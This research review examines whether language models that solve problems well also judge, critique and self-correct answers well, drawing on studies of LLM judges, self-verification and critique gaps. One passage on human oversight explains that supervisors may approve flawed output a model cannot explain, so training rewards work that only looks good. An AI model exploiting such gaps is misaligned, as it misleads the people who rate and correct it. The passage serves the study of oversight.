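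A useful baseline for these results is a judge that only solves the problem again and accepts an answer if it matches its own. If the judge solves a problem with probability s, and two wrong answers never agree, it accepts a fraction s of the right answers and rejects all the wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy is then (1 + s) / 2, which rises linearly with s.

Real judges departed from that line on both hard and easy problems. In one group of hard mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B solved about 40% and had a balanced accuracy of about 70%, as the formula predicts. Qwen3-32B solved about 60%, for which the formula predicts 80%, but its balanced accuracy was also about 70%. In the easiest group, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything and should have judged almost perfectly, but their judging accuracies differed by about ten points.

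There are at least two possible reasons. Wrong answers sometimes agree, which leads such a judge to accept them. Judges may also do less work than solvers, so a model that can solve a problem may not do so when asked only for a verdict. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, GPT-4o wrote an average of 482 tokens to solve a problem but only 193 to judge an answer to it.

### When judges solve the problem themselves

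However, judges often work out an answer themselves, and it can mislead them when it is wrong. In one of the problems, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The chance that the bags match again is 1/3, because two of the six balls in Bob's bag have the colour that Alice gave him. GPT-4o, acting as judge, calculated 1/5 and rejected a correct solution.

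GPT-4.1-mini classified 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrong rejections on hard problems as involving such a mistake. About three fifths therefore had some other cause, unless GPT-4.1-mini missed many mistakes.

Judges did worse than chance on the hard reasoning questions, which also suggests that they solve the problem themselves. Many of these questions have only three options. A judge that always arrives at a wrong option will reject every right answer and accept any wrong answer that matches its own. If the wrong answers are evenly split between the two wrong options, it will accept half of them, and its balanced accuracy will be 25%. With ten options, the same judge would reject eight ninths of the wrong answers and score 44%, much closer to the 50% expected by chance. Consistent with this, Zhou and colleagues saw no such dip on the knowledge questions, which have up to ten options, or in mathematics,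 where answers are open-ended.

### Stronger solvers make errors that are harder to catch

How well a model judges also depends on which model wrote the answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers by the weaker Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. This comparison used only problems that every solver had answered wrongly at least once, so both sets of errors came from the same problems.

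Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of mistakes that models make. One problem was to find the probability that two random choices from the first six primes have an even sum. Llama-3.1-8B correctly wrote that the sum is odd when exactly one of the numbers is 2, but then counted that case as even and got 1 instead of 13/18. Qwen2.5-72B detected the contradiction. Stronger solvers make fewer such errors. Their wrong solutions more often contain an early mistake, such as a missed case, and the remaining steps follow consistently from it.

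Shared blind spots may contribute, since both Qwen models come from the same developer. Lu and colleagues, who compared 37 models, also found verification particularly effective when the solver and verifier came from different model families. But shared blind spots cannot be the whole explanation, because in all three subjects nearly all of Zhou and colleagues' judges missed more errors as the solver got stronger.

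This makes the overall correlation a limited guide to how well judges check the best models. A judge's average score includes many errors by weak solvers, which are easier to catch. When the solver was strong, using GPT-4o as the judge instead of the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B brought little benefit, because both missed many of the errors. The benefit was larger for weaker solvers. On fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering answers by GPT-4o's verdicts narrowed the gap between Gemma-2-9B and the stronger, larger Gemma-2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

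Zhou and colleagues repeated some of these tests with the larger Qwen3-235B, with two models that reason at length, and with different instructions to the judge. The effect of the solver's strength remained each time. The reasoning models caught more errors on easier problems, whereas difficulty had no consistent effect on how many errors the other judges caught.

### Newer models and written critiques

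The studies so far mostly cover models from 2024 and score only verdicts. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus as well as much weaker ones such as GPT-3.5. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, and the other seven answered it. The model that wrote the question either accepted each answer or wrote a critique naming a specific fault, such as an invalid step. Other models voted on whether the critique was right, and people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science decided the cases where those models disagreed.

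The models differed much more in solving than in critiquing. Measured against GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting, the share of correct answers ranged from 16% to 99% across models, while their critiques agreed with GPT-5.4 between 88% and 96% of the time. Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. A correlation coefficient would not show this difference in range. Even if the best solvers were always the best critics, ten more points in solving would go with only about one more point in critiquing.

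However, the test probably made the weak critics look better than they were. They criticised answers to questions they had written, and the procedure discards a question if its author's answer turns out to be wrong. A weak model would therefore mostly criticise answers to questions it could solve. The rate of agreement, unlike balanced accuracy, also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers.

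Marro and colleagues also gave each model one rating for answering and another for what they call benchmarking. The two ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.69. But the benchmarking rating combines the ability to write hard questions with the ability to find errors. The researchers considered separating these abilities but found they could not, because when an answer survives criticism, either the question was easy or the critic missed a mistake.

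Checking someone else's critique was even easier. When GPT-3.5, the weakest solver, replaced the human adjudicators, the final ranking of the models barely changed (Spearman correlation of at least 0.98). So a model may be able to confirm a fault that someone has pointed out in a solution it could not have written. Finding the fault is harder, and the correlation between solving and criticising may depend on whether a test requires models to find faults or only to confirm them.

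A model's score as a judge also depends on how researchers run the test. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that open models judged proofs with higher balanced accuracy when they used more reasoning effort, and that combining verdicts from differently worded prompts helped too. A comparison that gives every judge the same prompt may therefore underestimate some of them. Chen, Wei and colleagues' main experiment is an extreme case, since it limited judges to single-token verdicts.

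### Could general ability explain the correlation?

None of this shows that solving helps judging or the reverse, because general ability could raise both. If a general factor, such as size or training data, correlated at 0.9 with both solving and judging, and nothing else connected the two, they would correlate at 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9). That is higher than Chen, Wei and colleagues found on MATH500 or MMLU. A general factor that correlated at about 0.95 with both would be enough to produce their highest figure, 0.899 for programming.

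The samples are also small. With eleven models, a standard 95% confidence interval around the MMLU correlation of 0.708 runs from about 0.19 to 0.92. Even this interval is too narrow, because it assumes the models are independent, and five of them are versions of Qwen2.5.

Chen, Wei and colleagues controlled for the order of the answers and for pairs that had no single right answer. Zhou and colleagues controlled for the mix of right and wrong answers and gave all the judges the same material. Neither team adjusted the correlation for model size or training data, nor did Liu and colleagues.

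In Liu and colleagues' results, however, IFEval scores correlated more strongly with the Chatbot Arena ranking (Spearman correlation 0.919) than scores on either version of their judging test did. IFEval tests whether a model can follow precise instructions, mainly about format, and a program marks the answers, so it involves no judging. If following formatting rules predicts the quality of a model's responses at least as well as judging does, then judging need not have any special connection with writing good responses, and both may simply be signs of a capable model.

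Larger models are not always better judges. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B judged better than Qwen2.5-14B (82.7% to 73.8%) and better than Llama-3.1-70B, which is ten times its size. But differences in training could also explain this.

A better test is whether models that are unusually good at solving for their size are also unusually good at judging. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) came close to this test in *FormalRewardBench*, using proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They gave models 250 pairs of proofs, one correct and one faulty in each pair, and asked them to pick the correct one. A model had to choose correctly with the proofs shown in both orders, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 59.8%. The specialised theorem provers, trained to write Lean proofs, did worst. The best of them, Gödel-Prover-V2-32B, scored 24.4%,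 compared with 37.6% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a general coding model of the same size.

Ulusan and colleagues conclude that skill at proving theorems does not transfer to judging proofs, because these models learned to write correct proofs but never to detect errors. That may be right, but some of the scores are too low to reflect poor judgement alone. Another prover got 0.8%, far below chance. A model that always picks the first proof would score zero under this rule, as would one that never gives a usable verdict. Specialised training may have left these models unable to follow the judging instructions, even if they could detect errors. When the models scored each proof separately, Gödel-Prover-V2-32B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B tied at 36.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 may also have had an advantage, since it wrote or edited the faulty proofs.

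Even on the more cautious reading, the provers show that better solvers are not always better judges. Training had made them very good at writing proofs, but no better than a general model at telling good proofs from bad. We would expect this if the usual correlation comes largely from broad training that improves both abilities.

Solving and judging are also linked within a single model, where differences in size and training cannot explain the link. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) found that two models were 34 to 46 percentage points more accurate at assessing solution steps on problems they had solved than on problems they had not. However, the solved problems may simply have been easier.

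## Tests of one model on the same problems

Researchers compare how well one model solves each problem with how well it judges answers to that problem. They try to hold other differences fixed, so that they can separate a real link between the two abilities from the effect of difficulty.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, did this with eleven models from the Llama, Gemini, Gemma and Mistral families. Each model answered a set of questions, reasoning step by step, and then judged three other models' answers to the same questions. For every verdict, the researchers recorded three facts as one (yes) or zero (no):

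- G: the judge solved the problem itself.
- J: the judge's verdict was right.
- A: the answer it judged was correct.

G and J can be correlated even when the judge has no ability to judge answers. Suppose a judge accepts every answer without reading it, so its verdict is right whenever the answer is. Suppose also that the judge and the model that wrote the answers each solve 60% of the problems, and that both solve the same 45%, because some problems are easy for everyone. The judge's verdicts are then right on 75% of the problems it can solve (0.45 / 0.60) and on only 37.5% of those it can't (0.15 / 0.40), which gives a correlation of 0.375 between G and J. All eleven real judges also accepted more answers than were correct, by an average of 11 to 22 percentage points.

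Lin and colleagues therefore calculated a partial correlation, which removes the part of the link between G and J that comes from A. Writing r for the ordinary correlation between two of the three:

partial correlation = (r_GJ − r_GA × r_JA) / √((1 − r_GA²) × (1 − r_JA²))

For example, if r_GJ is 0.45, r_GA is 0.375 and r_JA is 0.6, the partial correlation is 0.30.

The partial correlations were low. On 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, they ranged from 0.13 to 0.29 across the eleven judges, with an average of 0.23. They varied more on two smaller sets, from 0.06 to 0.38 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and from 0.12 to 0.46 on writing tasks. Of these 33 values, 25 were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. But when the researchers compared the eleven models with one another, the better solvers were clearly the better judges, as in the studies that found correlations of 0.7 to 0.97 across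 models.

### How weak is a weak correlation?

Lin and colleagues conclude that a model's judging is largely independent of its solving, but a judge that relies entirely on solving could produce the same numbers.

Suppose that half the problems are easy and half are hard, and that both models solve an easy one 90% of the time and a hard one 30% of the time. This gives the same 60% and 45% as before. Suppose also that the judge solves each problem again before its verdict and accepts an answer only if it matches its own, and that two wrong answers never match. If the judge's second attempt always has the same result as its first, the partial correlation is 0.74. If the second attempt has the same chance of success but is otherwise independent of the first, the partial correlation is 0.27. That is close to what Lin and colleagues measured, even though the judge in this example only solves problems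 and compares answers.

So the low values may partly reflect how much a model's answers vary between attempts. Averaging over hundreds of problems cancels most of this noise, which helps explain why correlations across models are so much higher. Differences in general ability between models also raise those correlations.

GSM8K scores also limit how high the correlation can be. A model that solves 97 of 100 problems and gives 90 right verdicts cannot have a correlation above 0.53, even if it misjudges all three problems it failed to solve. Differences in difficulty may instead raise the correlation, because holding A fixed does not make all problems equally hard. Some of the remaining correlation may come from problems that are easy both to solve and to judge.

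Lin and colleagues also showed each judge its own earlier answer as a reference. The partial correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 now exceeded 0.5. We would expect this rise if variation between attempts had been hiding the link, but the method also produces part of it, because a verdict that follows the judge's earlier answer depends on whether that answer was right. On MMLU-Pro, the technique improved verdicts only for models that could answer more than half of the questions.

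### Giving the judge the right answer

A better way to deal with difficulty is to keep the questions and answers the same and change what the judge knows. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had six models answer 160 questions on business and finance and 40 on mathematics and reasoning. Analysts with finance degrees marked the answers, and five of the models then judged them. The models judged without a reference answer, with their own answer as a reference, or with a correct answer that a person had written or corrected.

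The researchers measured agreement with the analysts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. These are the results for four judges that marked answers one at a time:

| Judge | Questions it answered correctly, no reference | Questions it got wrong, no reference | Questions it got wrong, own answer as reference | Questions it got wrong, human reference |
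|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

Three of the four models judged much worse on the questions they had got wrong. Yi 1.5 34B judged poorly both on questions it had got right and on those it had got wrong.

The last column is the most informative. GPT-4o was better at judging answers to questions it had got wrong, when given a correct reference, than answers to questions it had got right, when given none. Answers to hard questions may still be harder to assess, but these judges' main problem was not having the right answer. A reference also helped them on questions they could answer, but much less. GPT-4o's agreement rose by 0.13 on those questions and by 0.46 on the ones it had got wrong.

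When Krumdick and colleagues edited correct references so that they ended in a wrong result, the judges rejected many correct answers, far more than when they saw an unrelated reference or none. Occasionally a judge noticed that the reference was wrong and overruled it. Zhou and colleagues found that a judge's own mistaken solution also leads it to reject many correct answers.

An overall score can hide these differences between the groups. GPT-4o's agreement over all the questions was 0.48, higher than on either group separately (0.46 and 0.21). This can happen because a judge gets credit in the pooled score for accepting more answers on the questions that most models get right, even if it can't tell right answers from wrong ones within each group.

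The link between solving and judging is similar in size in both studies, although Krumdick and colleagues call it strong and Lin and colleagues call it weak. If half of the answers are correct, a kappa of 0.62 means that 81% of the verdicts are right, and a kappa of 0.21 means that 60.5% are. For a judge that can answer half of the questions, this difference in accuracy gives a correlation of about 0.23, the same as Lin and colleagues' average on MMLU-Pro. The correlation looks small, but a difference of twenty percentage points in accuracy matters a great deal to anyone relying on the verdicts.

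### Errors that the judge would have made itself

A judge that compares answers with its own accepts any wrong answer it would have given itself. How much this matters depends on how often models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

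One model's answers then served as the answer key for marking the other models. No model gave verdicts in this test, so it shows how a judge would rate models if it only compared their answers with its own. Such a judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones.

Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and the other model on 60, with both right on 55. Then only the other model is right on 5 questions, and both are wrong on 15. The judge rejects the 5 correct answers because they differ from its own. If the two models give the same wrong answer on 9 of the 15 questions, the judge accepts those 9, and the other model scores 64 instead of 60. If they gave the same wrong answer on only 5, the score would be correct, although ten of the verdicts would be mistaken. With the roles reversed and 9 matching errors, the weaker model would give the stronger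 one a score of 64 instead of 80.

More accurate models share more of their errors. On the smaller leaderboard, two models of average accuracy gave the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions that both got wrong. The figure was about 74% for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Having the same developer added only two points. On the larger leaderboard, accuracy had a smaller effect than a shared developer or architecture. The same increase in accuracy added about five points, a shared developer seven and a shared architecture eight. Some of the effect of accuracy may come from mistakes in the answer keys, because accurate models would agree on a right answer that the key marks as wrong. But if the pattern is real, using a judge from another model family, which Lu and colleagues found helpful, may help less as models improve.

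Self-verification should be the worst case, since the judge is reading an answer it actually gave. Krumdick and colleagues' findings fit this expectation. Their judges accepted wrong answers more often when the answers were their own, and the difference was particularly large when the judges had no reference answer or used their own answer as the reference.

### Producing an answer and choosing one

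*The Generative AI Paradox* (West and colleagues, 2023) compared how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produce an answer with how well they choose one from a list, using 13 datasets of dialogue, reading comprehension, summarisation and everyday reasoning. On 10 of the datasets, at least one of the two models beat humans at producing answers but did worse than humans at choosing the right one. On 7 of those 10, both models did.

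The models also did poorly when errors were subtle. GPT-4 always chose the right summary of a news article when the wrong options were about something else, but only 19% of the time when they were wrong in small ways. People did about equally well in both cases. In another test, the models answered questions about passages they had written and often made mistakes that human readers did not.

West and colleagues take this as evidence that models can create what they do not understand. But the comparison favours producing, because raters passed any acceptable answer and an open-ended request has many, while the choosing test had only one right option and the researchers had made some of the others deliberately misleading. The human scores also came from different people, since crowdworkers took the choosing test but the scores for producing were ratings of the datasets' reference answers, which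 others had written. The claim is also about models relative to humans, so a model could be better at choosing than at producing and still fit the paradox, if the difference is larger in humans.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, made the comparison fairer by using the same answers and the same scoring for both abilities. A model wrote several answers to each question. Its score for producing answers was the quality of one picked at random, and its score for choosing was the quality of the one it selected as best. The researchers tested 14 models from the Llama, Phi, Mixtral and GPT families on school mathematics, trivia, instruction following and questions that invite popular misconceptions.

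In 54 of 56 comparisons, choosing was not reliably better than producing. The two exceptions were on trivia, where Llama-2-70B scored 3.2 points higher when choosing and GPT-3.5 scored 2.1 points higher. Llama-2-7B did far worse at choosing on trivia, scoring 20.2% compared with 37.1% when producing. Giving the Llama-2 chat models more examples, or examples with reasoning, made little difference.

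These results rule out large gains but not small ones. Llama-2-70B gained 2.2 points on the mathematics problems, which was not statistically significant even with 1,319 problems. The possible gain was also limited, because choosing among a model's answers to a problem makes no difference when they are all right or all wrong. GPT-4-turbo already got 93.6% of the mathematics problems right, and choosing raised this to 94.3%.

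The kind of error mattered more than the format of the test. When Jiang and colleagues replaced a model's wrong trivia answers with correct answers to other questions, models were much better at choosing the right answer than at producing it. In the mathematics test, multiplying or dividing the wrong answers by 100 also made the right answer easier to choose. So these models could recognise an answer that was obviously out of place, but they had trouble with plausible wrong answers they had produced themselves, which are the kind a model has to catch when it checks its own work.

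The stronger models in the test did slightly better at choosing among their own attempts. On the mathematics problems, choosing lowered the scores of the Llama-2 chat models by 3 to 6 points, but raised those of the two later Llama-3 models trained to follow instructions by 0.6 and 1.0 points. Marro and colleagues found that much newer models seem to be good at catching errors in other models' answers. But they did not test choosing among a model's own attempts, so their result does not overturn the earlier finding.

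### Keeping right answers and repairing wrong ones

In self-correction, a model reviews its own answer and may replace it. This takes both abilities, since the model has to notice that something is wrong and then find something better. Studies have disagreed about whether it helps. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, explain why by splitting the outcome into two rates. The confidence level is the share of right answers that are still right after the review. The critique score is the share of wrong answers that become right. The accuracy after the review is then:

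accuracy after = accuracy before × confidence level + (1 − accuracy before) × critique score

The term "critique score" is a little misleading, because the model need not write a critique. In the main experiment, the researchers simply asked the question again after the model had answered. These are three of the results on GSM8K:

| Model | Right before | Right after | Right answers kept | Wrong answers repaired |
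|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 71.0% | 78.1% | 91.7% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.7% | 95.9% | 99.9% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 92.1% | 96.8% | 23.9% |

GPT-4 Turbo kept a larger share of its right answers than Llama-3-8B did, yet the review made it less accurate. So many of its answers were already right that spoiling 3.2% of them lowered its accuracy by 3.0 points, while correcting 23.9% of its few wrong answers raised it by only 1.5. It would have had to correct 47% of the wrong answers to break even. A very accurate model must therefore change very few of its right answers, or self-correction will lower its accuracy.

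Because accuracy before the review matters so much, Yang and colleagues also use a relative score. Writing p for the accuracy before the review and q for the accuracy after it:

relative score = (q − p²) / (2p − 2p²)

A score of 0.5 means no change. A model scores 0 if it corrects none of its wrong answers and keeps a share p of its right ones. It scores 1 if it corrects a share p of its wrong answers and keeps all its right ones. Llama-3-8B scores 0.67 and GPT-4 Turbo scores 0.37.

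Neither rate measures error detection by itself. The model in the earlier example, which solves easy problems 90% of the time and hard ones 30% of the time, could ignore its first answer and try again. It would keep 75% of its right answers and repair 37.5% of its wrong ones, but its accuracy would stay at 60%. A high repair rate may therefore only mean that the model got lucky on a second attempt. Only a net improvement in accuracy suggests that the review helped.

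### The trade-off between confidence and critique

Yang and colleagues found that instructions which made a model repair more of its wrong answers usually made it keep fewer of its right ones, and vice versa. When they told Llama-3-8B to look for errors, the average repair rate over three benchmarks rose from 29.3% to 48.7%, but the share of right answers it kept fell from 90.9% to 67.8%. Encouraging confidence had the opposite effect. On GSM8K, by their formula, the instruction to look for errors would turn a seven-point gain in accuracy into a two-point loss. Worked examples of answers that a model had kept or repaired shifted the balance in the same way.

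This may only be a change in how willing the model is to revise, rather than a conflict between two abilities. BoolQ can be used to check because its questions are yes-or-no, so changing a wrong answer always corrects it. Youden's J, a judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, is then the share of right answers kept plus the share of wrong answers corrected, minus 100%. A model that changes answers at random has a J of zero, however often it changes them.

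| Model and treatment (BoolQ) | Right answers kept | Wrong answers repaired | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, question repeated | 86.0% | 29.8% | 16 points |
| Llama-3-8B, encouraged to be confident | 96.1% | 8.9% | 5 points |
| Llama-3-8B, told to find errors | 54.6% | 62.3% | 17 points |
| Llama-2-7B, trained on answers only | 75.8% | 42.8% | 19 points |
| Llama-2-7B, trained only to keep right answers | 99.1% | 1.0% | 0 points |
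| Llama-2-7B, trained only to repair wrong ones | 1.3% | 98.9% | 0 points |
| Llama-2-7B, trained on both | 83.7% | 57.8% | 42 points |

Telling Llama-3-8B to find errors more than doubled its repair rate but barely changed J. The model changed many more answers without getting better at telling which ones needed it. Encouraging confidence lowered J, but a model that hardly ever changes an answer cannot have a large J. The trade-off under different prompts is therefore mostly between keeping wrong answers and changing right ones, which provides little evidence about whether solving and judging conflict.

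The last four rows come from an experiment that trained Llama-2-7B to give the correct answer to a question after seeing a first answer. The model learned to keep any answer when all the first answers in training were right, and to change any answer when all were wrong, so neither version could tell right answers from wrong ones. With a mixture of right and wrong first answers, J rose to 42 points, and the model's review raised accuracy from 62.4% to 74.0%.

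On GSM8K, the model's first answers were slightly less accurate after training on the mixture than after ordinary training on answers (36.0% compared with 39.3%), but its answers after the review were more accurate (44.2% compared with 40.3%). On MMLU, its first answers were slightly better than after ordinary training. Combining the mixture with ordinary training gave high accuracy both before and after the review, so the loss in first-answer accuracy was avoidable, at least in this one small model.

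### When self-critique made GPT-4 worse

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested a longer form of self-correction. GPT-4 proposed a solution to a puzzle and judged it. If it rejected the solution, it wrote a critique and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a program can check the answers to these puzzles, so the results show in detail how self-correction can fail.

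In the Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Graph colouring means colouring points so that no two linked points share a colour. In Blocksworld, the solver finds a series of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names disguised.

| Task | Solved in one attempt | Solved with self-critique | Solved in 15 guesses checked by a program | Correct solutions GPT-4 accepted | Wrong solutions GPT-4 accepted |
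|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 28% | 79% | 10% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 40% | 4% | 7% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 68% | 85% | 19% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 9% | 3% | 0.5% |

Self-critique helped in Blocksworld and hurt in the other three. The clearest failure was graph colouring, where GPT-4 rejected 96% of the valid solutions and so discarded most of its own correct answers. Its verdicts were right 72% of the time, but only because most of the solutions it judged were wrong. Graph colouring is a standard example of a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check, since checking only requires comparing the colours at the two ends of each link. Yet GPT-4's critiques often mentioned links that did not exist.

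The Game of 24 is more puzzling, because GPT-4 judged solutions fairly well there. If each guess had an independent 5% chance of being right, a judge with these error rates would raise the score to about 26% over 15 rounds. That assumption is too generous, since it also predicts a score of 54% with a perfect judge, and the actual score was 28%. But even half of 26% would be far more than the actual 3%. One possible reason is that the error rates come from a wider set of puzzles, including easier ones, so GPT-4 may have judged worse on the puzzles it was trying to solve. Another is that its often mistaken critiques steered later attempts away from the right answer.

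GPT-4 also sometimes did the arithmetic correctly and still gave the wrong verdict. When it was shown expressions that equal 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but accepted only 79.1%. A model that computes and checks with partly separate circuits could make this kind of mistake.

Stechly and colleagues then let a program judge the answers and varied how much detail it gave GPT-4 about each failure. They conclude that the content of the feedback hardly matters, which holds for three of the tasks, where GPT-4 did about as well by guessing until the program accepted an answer. In Blocksworld, however, GPT-4 solved 60% of the problems when the program only reported that a plan was wrong, 72% with 25 guesses and no feedback, and 87% when the program identified the first faulty step. So an accurate critique can help a model solve problems that it would otherwise fail, even when the model cannot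 reliably write such a critique itself.

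## How the gap changes as models get better at solving

A model that is better at solving tasks makes fewer mistakes, and the ones it still makes are harder to detect, but it is usually a better judge too. Whether checking its own answers becomes more or less useful depends on which of these changes is larger. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in 2022 with five models of different ability, all now long outdated.

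They trained each model to summarise one aspect of a text (such as a story's setting), to judge whether a summary had flaws, and to write critiques. One network learned all three tasks, so they expected that a mistake it could recognise in one role would also be available to it in the others. To put the abilities on a single scale, they measured each by the quality of the summary it leads to:

- **Answering:** the quality of one summary, picked at random.
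- **Discriminating**, their word for judging: the model writes two summaries, and its own verdicts decide which one to keep.
- **Critiquing:** the model writes two summaries and a critique of each. People rate how serious the criticised flaws are, and the summary with the less serious flaw is kept.

Subtracting one quality from another gives three gaps. The gap between answering and discriminating measures how much a model's verdicts improve its work, and the gap between answering and critiquing measures the same for its critiques. The gap between critiquing and discriminating measures how much better the model is at recognising a flawed summary than at saying what is wrong with it. The method keeps these gaps small. Even a perfect judge would score only 75% against a random pick from the two summaries, because half the time both picks are the same summary, which counts as half a win. The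 method's advantage is that it gives a model no credit for merely knowing which questions are hard.

Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their summaries were also harder to criticise. The share of summaries in which people found no flaws rose from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the strongest. Larger models still found a real flaw more often when criticising their own flawed summaries, so their skill as critics grew faster than the difficulty of criticising their summaries.

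But discriminating improved too. On summarisation, it beat critiquing by about the same amount at every model size, so even the largest model recognised some flawed summaries without being able to name the flaw. Results were mixed on four artificial tasks, with discriminating ahead on logic puzzles and critiquing ahead on addition and reading comprehension. Critiquing may sometimes lead because the model can suggest a fault it is unsure about and someone else decides whether it is real. Discriminating can also lead without the model knowing of a particular flaw, since it may only have noticed a writing style that often goes with poor summaries.

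The gap between discriminating and critiquing matters for human oversight of AI. People train and supervise models partly by rating their output, which gets harder as the output gets longer or more technical. Critiques can help, because confirming a bug that someone points out is easier than finding it. People found about 50% more flaws with model-written critiques. When a summary contained a deliberately hidden flaw, they found it 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without.

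But a critique only helps with flaws the model can put into words. If a model can tell that an answer is bad but cannot explain why, its supervisors may approve the answer, and training on their approval rewards work that merely looks good. Making the models larger did not reduce this problem in these summarisation tests. However, the measurements relied on people who missed many flaws. They criticised 54% of the best model's summaries without help and 78% with help.

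### Improvement relative to the errors that remain

Song and colleagues tested many more models, all of them base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. They calculated the relative gap by dividing the improvement on each problem by the largest improvement possible, then averaging the results. Suppose selection raises the share of correct answers from 40% to 55% on one problem and from 90% to 95% on another. The relative gap is the average of 25% and 50%, or 37.5%. The absolute gap is the average of 15 and 5 percentage points, or 10 points.

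On school and competition mathematics, each tenfold increase in pretraining computation widened the relative gap by about the same amount, though that amount differed between model families. This trend appeared when the models explained their reasoning and then gave a score from 1 to 10. When they only chose between "Correct" and "Incorrect", the gap was less stable, and even some medium-sized models gained nothing. Most of the smallest models gained nothing with any judging method.

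The absolute gap had no such trend. When Qwen-2 models with 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters scored their own answers after reasoning, they gained 0.6, 2.8, 2.0 and 2.1 points respectively. A single method of judging understates what a model can detect. The largest model gained at most 2.5 points from any one of three methods, but 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three.

Song and colleagues also trained Qwen-1.5 models over repeated rounds, each time on the answers that the models had just generated and accepted. The gap fell to almost zero within two or three rounds, about equally fast for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The answers also became less varied. A model became more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts but less likely to solve it within many, possibly because it had rejected correct answers that it rarely gave. A gap near zero can therefore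 mean that a model has already learned what it can from its own verdicts.

### Strong solvers that gain little from checking themselves

Lu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite trend. They tested 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, puzzles, general knowledge and science. Their main comparison used the 21 post-trained models, which had further training after pretraining. These were Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, and small DeepSeek models trained on the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1.

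Better solvers generally gave more accurate verdicts. When a model judges its own answers, this is partly automatic, because a strong solver scores well as a judge even if it accepts everything. But better solvers also accepted a larger share of wrong answers, both their own and those of other models in their family. When they judged other families, they accepted slightly fewer wrong answers than weak solvers did.

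Verifier gain was smallest when models judged their own answers, and it was no larger for better solvers. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models produced almost no gain when judging themselves, but much more when judging models from other families. Because verifier gain is an estimate, the researchers also compared it with the real improvements in 144 pairs of solver and judge. The solver tried each problem until the judge accepted an answer, up to ten times. The estimate predicted the improvements well.

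They found a similar pattern when they compared base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training, which for these models included reinforcement learning, improved solving by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. It made self-verification less useful in both families and cross-family verification more useful. The post-trained models rejected fewer correct answers but accepted more of their own wrong ones. Since developers change many things during post-training, this comparison cannot show which change was responsible.

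### Why a gap can shrink while judging stays the same

The two studies used different kinds of models, but they also used different measures, and this alone could produce the apparent conflict. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, no matter how good the solver is, and that all the problems are equally hard:

| Correct before selection | Correct after selection | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
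|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31.0% | 11.0 points | 14% |
| 50% | 64.3% | 14.3 points | 29% |
| 80% | 87.8% | 7.8 points | 39% |
| 95% | 97.2% | 2.2 points | 43% |

The judge is equally good in every row, but as the solver improves, the relative gap triples while the absolute gap rises and then nearly disappears. The absolute gap falls because few errors are left to remove, as with the earlier Model B. The relative gap is smaller when the solver is weak because the judge sees many wrong answers for every right one, so wrong answers make up more of those it accepts.

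So neither trend is good evidence about how well models judge. Even if all the models judged equally well, Song and colleagues' relative gap could grow with model size, and Lu and colleagues' verifier gain could shrink for stronger models.

The same arithmetic affects the comparison between self-verification and cross-family verification. A strong model that judges itself is judging a strong solver, while the other families it judges include solvers as weak as a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The judge in the table gains 2 points from a solver that is right 95% of the time and 14 points from one that is right half the time. Some of the advantage of cross-family verification may therefore come from having weaker solvers to correct. Comparing solvers with equal accuracy would avoid this problem.

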